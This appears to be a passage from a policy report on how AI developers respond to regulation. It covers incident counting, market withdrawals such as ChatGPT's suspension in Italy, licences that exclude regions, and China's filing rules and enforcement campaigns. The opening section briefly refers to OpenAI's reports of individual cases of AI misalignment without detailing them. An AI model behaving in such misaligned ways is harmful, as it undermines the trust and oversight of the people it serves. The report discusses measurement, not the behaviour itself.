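### Why known incidents don't give a rate

Nobody has measured what share of incidents comes to light, or what share of smuggled chips does, so if ten incidents become public, the true number could be 12 or 1,000. OpenAI warned that its reports describe individual cases and are not evidence of how often misalignment occurs, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). California's Attorney General has counted 80 incidents, which is at best a minimum.

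Ecologists estimate the size of animal populations with a method called capture-recapture, which could also estimate the total number of incidents. If company reviews found 20 incidents, outsiders found 10, and 5 appeared on both lists, the estimated total would be 20 × 10 / 5 = 40. This works only if the two searches are independent and every incident is equally likely to be found. Neither is true here, because a news story may prompt a company to search its logs, and large attacks are more likely than small ones to appear on both lists. Both increase the overlap and make the estimate too low. Outsiders also have almost no chance of finding an incident that stayed entirely inside a company.

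Comparing developers by their number of known incidents is just as unreliable. A company that searches billions of runs and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that never searches. If regulators punish developers for the number of incidents they report, developers will have a reason to search less.

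## Withdrawing from a market or operating without registration

A developer that doesn't want to report to a country's regulator can stop serving people there, or keep serving them without registering and leave the regulator to find it. Withdrawals are fairly easy to document, because users notice when a product disappears and the company usually gives a reason. Unregistered services rarely leave a public record until an authority acts against them, and most of the evidence on them comes from China.

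### What a company gains and loses by leaving

A company can pull back from a market in five ways. It can *threaten to leave*, which may persuade legislators to soften a rule and requires very little of the company. It can *delay a product* until the rules are clearer, or launch it but *withhold one feature*. A company that publishes its model's weights can *exclude a region in the licence*, so that people there have no legal right to use the model. It can also *relocate* its staff or headquarters while its products stay on sale.

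Let M be the yearly profit a company makes in a market before it pays for compliance, and C the yearly cost of complying. The company then earns

M − C if it stays and complies

M − p × d × F if it stays and violates the rule

0 if it leaves

where p × d × F is the expected penalty from the deterrence condition. Leaving is the best choice only if M is smaller than both C and the expected penalty.

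A developer that makes €600 million a year in the EU won't leave to save €20 million in compliance costs. But it will withhold a feature that earns €5 million a year and would need €20 million of legal and engineering work, as long as the expected penalties for launching it anyway exceed €5 million. Companies are therefore likely to withhold features much more often than they abandon markets. Where enforcement is weak, they may ignore the rule instead, because that is cheaper than leaving.

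Fines based on worldwide sales make leaving more attractive to a company with little local business. If a developer makes 2% of its sales in the EU, the AI Act's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide sales is one and a half times its yearly EU sales. But a company that leaves may permanently lose customers to competitors, and it saves less if it has to do the same compliance work for another country.

Developers can't yet make this comparison for Australia, which has proposed six duties for frontier companies seeking to operate there. EconoTimes reports that nobody has published an estimate of the compliance costs. The Australian government expects the duties to build trust and attract investment, so it is assuming that they will raise M by more than they cost.

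A software developer can leave a market much faster than a manufacturer can. A carmaker that closes a plant has to pay off its workers and sell its machines at a loss, and would need years to build another. A developer that serves French customers from data centres in Texas can block French users today and readmit them next month. Because returning is so easy, a developer can leave while a rule is uncertain or a regulator is active and come back when the situation improves. Leaving is harder for a developer that sells to businesses, since customers who have built products on its model may have contracts and will hesitate to rely on it again.

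### ChatGPT's four weeks away from Italy

The best-known withdrawal came in 2023, when OpenAI closed ChatGPT to users in Italy after an order from the country's data protection authority, the Garante. On 20 March, the Garante received a report of a data breach that affected ChatGPT users' conversations and subscribers' payment information. On 31 March it temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italian users' data, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Restores ChatGPT in Italy, Addresses Regulator Demands* (2023) reports that the regulator said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models and no filter to keep out children under 13.

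The Garante offered to lift the ban if OpenAI met a list of conditions by 30 April. It gave OpenAI until 15 May to run a campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet telling people how it used their data for training, according to the Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023). ChatGPT returned on 28 April, two days before the first deadline. By then OpenAI had given users and non-users more information about their data and easier ways to exercise their rights, according to the regulator's statement in ANSA (2023). People could also refuse to let OpenAI train on their data, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy, but OpenAI still under review* (2023).

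The suspension therefore ended with changes to the product, though we can't tell from ChatGPT's return how well OpenAI carried them out. The Garante continued its inquiry and fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024. OpenAI said it would appeal and complained that the fine was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue during the period in question, which implies revenue of less than €1 million. With so little money at stake in Italy, a stronger reason for OpenAI to settle quickly was probably that the same privacy law applies throughout the EU and European regulators had already formed a joint task force on ChatGPT.

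### OpenAI's remarks about leaving the EU

Less than a month after ChatGPT returned to Italy, Sam Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI could "cease operating" in the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act (Perrigo, 2023, *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Altman Warns*). He also told Reuters that the current draft would be "overregulating" but that he had heard it would be pulled back.

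European politicians took this as a bargaining move. Thierry Breton, the EU's industry commissioner, accused Altman of attempting blackmail (Malay Mail, 2023). Kim van Sparrentak, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the law, said that if OpenAI couldn't meet basic requirements, its systems weren't fit for the European market. Two days after his first remarks, Altman wrote that OpenAI was excited to keep operating in Europe and had "no plans to leave" (DW, 2023).

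OpenAI did not withdraw, and it later agreed to sign the AI Act's code of practice. The Decoder (2023) argued that the company had never planned to give up a market of more than 500 million people to Google. That seems right, since M was large and nobody yet knew C. But Altman may also have been expressing a real legal concern about the draft, which legislators were still changing. Many companies and governments were lobbying over the Act, so we can't tell from its later changes whether his remark had any effect.

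### Features that Apple and Meta held back

In June 2024, Apple announced it would not release three features in the EU that year, including Apple Intelligence, its set of AI tools. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires the largest technology companies to let rivals' products work with their own. Apple said this requirement could force it to weaken users' privacy and security. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, suggested that Apple was admitting the features would restrict competition.

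Apple Intelligence reached European iPhones at the end of March 2025, about five months after American ones, although the law remained in force. The same update added French, German, Italian and Spanish, so translation rather than regulation may explain some of the delay. Another of the three features, which lets people control an iPhone from a Mac, was still unavailable in the EU in September 2025.

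Meta delayed its AI assistant in Europe for a different reason. In June 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked it to hold off on training its models on public posts by European users of Facebook and Instagram. Meta paused the plan and said that without local data it could offer Europeans only a second-rate assistant, so it wouldn't launch one for the time being. In March 2025 it launched a limited version in 41 European countries, and said it hadn't trained the underlying model on EU users' data. The delay may have served partly to put pressure on the regulator, but Meta may also have needed the nine months to decide whether a limited product was worth releasing.

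Both companies' disputes were mainly about competition and privacy, not the AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025. They suggest that a large company will accept some lost European sales while it negotiates with a regulator. But we can't infer from them how a developer would respond to a demand for better safety tests, which it could meet without changing what the product does for customers.

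### Licences that exclude Europeans

In July 2024, Meta told the news site Axios that it would not release its next multimodal models (models that process images as well as text) in the EU because the regulatory environment there was too unpredictable. When it released Llama 3.2 that September, its terms did not allow people living in the EU or companies based there to use the multimodal versions, though the text-only versions remained available. Llama 4, released in April 2025, had the same exclusion.

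The terms exempted end users of products that contain the model. A company in Boston could therefore build a Llama 4 chatbot and offer it in Berlin, but a company in Berlin could not build one. This restricted Meta's direct dealings with European developers more than Europeans' access to the model. Besides responding to unpredictable regulation, Meta may have wanted to avoid a privacy dispute over the images it had trained on, or to show European politicians that strict rules could hurt their own companies.

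Tencent, a Chinese technology company, went further with some of its Hunyuan models. The licence for Hunyuan3D 2.0, a January 2025 model that generates 3D objects, does not apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Tencent used the same clause for later models that year. It gives no reason in the licence. The EU and South Korea had both recently passed general laws on AI, but the United Kingdom hadn't, so privacy or copyright law may have mattered as well.

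Most large companies will obey a licence that excludes their region because they don't want to be sued, but the licence can't remove copies of the model from computers there. If the model turns out to be dangerous, people in that region may face the same risk as everyone else, while their regulator has a weaker claim against the developer.

### Manus moves from China to Singapore

Manus, a start-up founded in China, sells an AI agent that carries out tasks such as research and booking travel. In 2025 it moved its headquarters to Singapore, transferred its core engineers there and dismissed most of its remaining staff in China. The company said it was adjusting its teams to operate more efficiently.

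Manus had several other reasons to move. An American venture capital firm had invested in it, and the United States restricts investment in Chinese AI companies. Its agent also relied on Anthropic's Claude models, which Anthropic doesn't offer in China. In December 2025, Meta announced that it would buy Manus, a sale that would have been much harder if the company were based in Beijing. The product stayed available abroad throughout.

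Manus was still subject to Chinese law after it moved. In January 2026, China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the sale complied with Chinese rules on exporting technology and investing abroad. Manus also builds on other companies' models, so its move is weak evidence of what a frontier developer would do to escape a safety law. A frontier developer might gain even less by moving. New York's RAISE Act, for example, would still cover a developer that moved from Manhattan to Texas but kept operating its models in New York.

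### New York employers that stopped using hiring tools

Companies can also withdraw from a regulated activity when nobody is enforcing the rule. Some New York employers gave up automated hiring tools to avoid the audits that Local Law 144 requires, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*. At the time, the city had received no complaints and brought no enforcement action. Michael Schulman, a lawyer who advises employers, said people had told him they had stopped using AI in hiring because of the law. Paradox.ai, which sells recruiting software, said many clients had contacted it with concerns.

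If these accounts are accurate, the law had some effect even though the expected fine was close to zero. An employer that could easily go back to reading applications by hand would have lost little by dropping the tool, and would have avoided publishing an audit that a rejected candidate could use in court.

But this evidence is weak because it comes mainly from one lawyer describing unnamed clients, with no figures on how many used such tools before or stopped afterwards. Employers may also have dropped a tool for other reasons, such as cost or poor results. Some may have told their lawyers that they had stopped while a recruiter kept using the software.

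### Unregistered companies and unregistered activities

Other companies stay in the market without appearing in the regulator's records. *Informal operation* means serving the public without a required filing or through unauthorised intermediaries, or making an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) available with no accountable provider in the country.

Gabriel Ulyssea's *Firms, Informality, and Development* (2018) distinguishes two decisions that Brazilian firms make. A firm first decides whether to register and, if it does, how many of its workers to hire off the books. In Ulyssea's model, the cost of hiding rises faster than the size of the firm because inspectors are more likely to notice a large one. Small, unproductive firms therefore tend to stay unregistered, while more productive firms register and may hide part of their workforce.

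Ulyssea estimated that registration costs alone kept about 9% of Brazil's unregistered firms from registering. Another 42% were productive enough to survive as registered firms but made more money by staying unregistered. The rest would have closed if forced to register. Making registration cheaper would therefore help only a few firms, and stricter enforcement would close many of the others.

These percentages describe Brazilian businesses, many of them tiny, so we shouldn't expect the same ones in AI. The two decisions are more applicable. A small company that puts a chatbot on the internet may never register because it doesn't expect anyone to look for it. A frontier developer can hardly hide, since its data centres are visible in satellite images and its investors want publicity, but it could still register and leave out one model or a risky internal use. New York's register of frontier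 developers will list companies, so checking it against hardware and sales records could reveal a company that hadn't registered but wouldn't show whether a registered company had left out a model.

A developer's absence from a country doesn't always keep its models out. OpenAI blocks access to its technology in mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau, but Chinese websites have offered ChatGPT without permission. Feng reports in *China names and shames agents offering unauthorised access to ChatGPT* that the authorities punished several of the websites' operators in the first half of 2024. App stores had already acted against similar services. On 31 July 2023, two weeks before China's rules on generative AI took effect, a leading store announced that it was removing almost 100 apps connected with ChatGPT, according to the lawyers 解 and 赵 (2023) in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*. The store told the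 developers that their apps lacked the permits needed to operate in China.

A foreign company may also serve a country's users directly while denying that the country's regulator has any authority over it. In January 2025, the Garante asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek how it handled Italian users' data. The company replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores on 29 January, and the next day the Garante ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI, by contrast, had changed its product in response to a similar order.

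DeepSeek had also published its models' weights, so the order couldn't stop other companies from running the models under their own names. A regulator could identify and question those providers. But people who run a downloaded model on their own computers have no provider, so the regulator can only turn to the original developer, who may be abroad and can't recall the copies.

### How filing works in China

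China has the most experience with unregistered AI services because it has required filings since 2023. A company that offers the public its own generative model must file with the national regulator, while an app that uses someone else's filed model registers with the regulator's local office. Both kinds of service must prominently display which filed or registered model they use and its number, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

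Companies start both procedures with their local authorities. A provider in Shanghai, for example, submits its papers to the city's internet regulator, according to Mok (2024), in *Announcement on Accepting the Record Filing of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Article 2 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023) exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A Chinese developer can therefore use a powerful model internally without filing it.

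The penalties are milder than the government first proposed. According to PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023), the final rules dropped a draft provision on fines and on ending a company's generative AI service. Where no other law sets a penalty, regulators first tell the provider to correct the problem, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the violation is serious. They can also use older laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law. MLex's *China's Chongqing penalizes AI providers for illegal generative services, content violations* reports that regulators in Chongqing penalised four providers for violating that law and the generative AI rules.

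Between the end of 2024 and 31 October 2026, the number of services the regulator had accepted rose from 302 to 1,245, and the number of apps its local offices had registered rose from 105 to 955. The 2024 figures come from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*. The table combines the regulator's latest notice with earlier figures from Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) and two reports by Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet: *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

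| Period in 2026 | Newly filed services | Newly registered apps |
|---|---|---|
| January–February | 48 | 46 |
| May–June | 120 | 68 |
| July–August | 124 | 133 |
| September–October | 133 | 224 |

An enforcement campaign began at the end of April and was due to last four months. New registrations more than tripled between May–June and September–October, while new filings rose by only 11%. The campaign may have scared developers of unregistered apps into registering them, especially since Huawei began to check for filings in its app store. But the number of AI apps was probably growing anyway. The figures count completed registrations, not applications, so faster processing by local offices could produce the same increase.

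### What the 2025 and 2026 campaigns removed

The 2025 campaign ran for three months in two phases, the first of which included a clean-up of illegal AI applications (Wininger, *China Launches Special Campaign*, 2025). CGTN's *China tackles over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025) reports that by 20 June regulators had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, removed 960,000 pieces of content and closed 3,700 accounts. The products included websites, AI agents and mini-programs, which are small apps that run inside a larger one.

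Shanghai had taken down about 2,700 AI agents by mid-June, according to TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025), which would be more than three quarters of the national figure. Either Shanghai made most of the country's takedowns or the two authorities counted differently, so the totals are a rough guide at best.

In 2026 the regulator listed seven targets for the first phase of its campaign on AI applications. The first was models that had not been filed as required, and the last was poor safety management of open-source models, according to HK01's *網信辦開展為期4個月專項行動 重點整治AI應用亂象 嚴打假信息*. By early July, the authorities had dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, as well as 26,000 accounts. They had also taken down more than 1,300 AI-related goods and nine open-source datasets, according to the regulator's notice in Xinhua's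 *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026).

Global Times' *Chinese internet regulator announces progress in AI rectification campaign* (2026) reports that all 14,000 products were removed, but the Chinese word in the notice, *chuzhi* (处置), means only that the authorities dealt with them. Some may only have needed a missing label added. The notice doesn't give the number of unfiled services, so we can't use it to estimate how many companies ignore the filing rules. The figure was four times the previous year's, but this could reflect more inspections, more AI products or a wider definition as well as more violations.

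The second phase focused on harmful content, such as fake disaster scenes and videos imitating celebrities. By 2 September, regulators had dealt with another 2,400 websites and apps and 49,000 accounts, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026). Companies that refused to correct violations faced a warning, a fine, removal from app stores or closure.

### Whether removed services come back

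Neither 2026 notice reports how many services returned after correcting a problem or came back under another name. The second notice names a few offending products but replaces some characters in each name with asterisks, which makes the products hard for outsiders to track. If the regulator published each product's filing status a few months after its removal, researchers could distinguish services that had registered from those that had closed or returned without registering.

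The regulator has some reason to think the problem persists. MLex's *China broadens AI cleanup campaign to target new security risks* (2026) reports that it ran a dedicated AI campaign in 2026 for the second year in a row, and unregistered services were a target in both years. Those targeted in the second year may have belonged to new companies rather than old offenders. A small provider that loses an app during a campaign can launch another one cheaply, and if it expects inspectors to move on after three or four months, it may wait for them to finish. A company such as Alibaba or DeepSeek can't do this, because regulators and millions of users would notice if it disappeared in May and returned in September.
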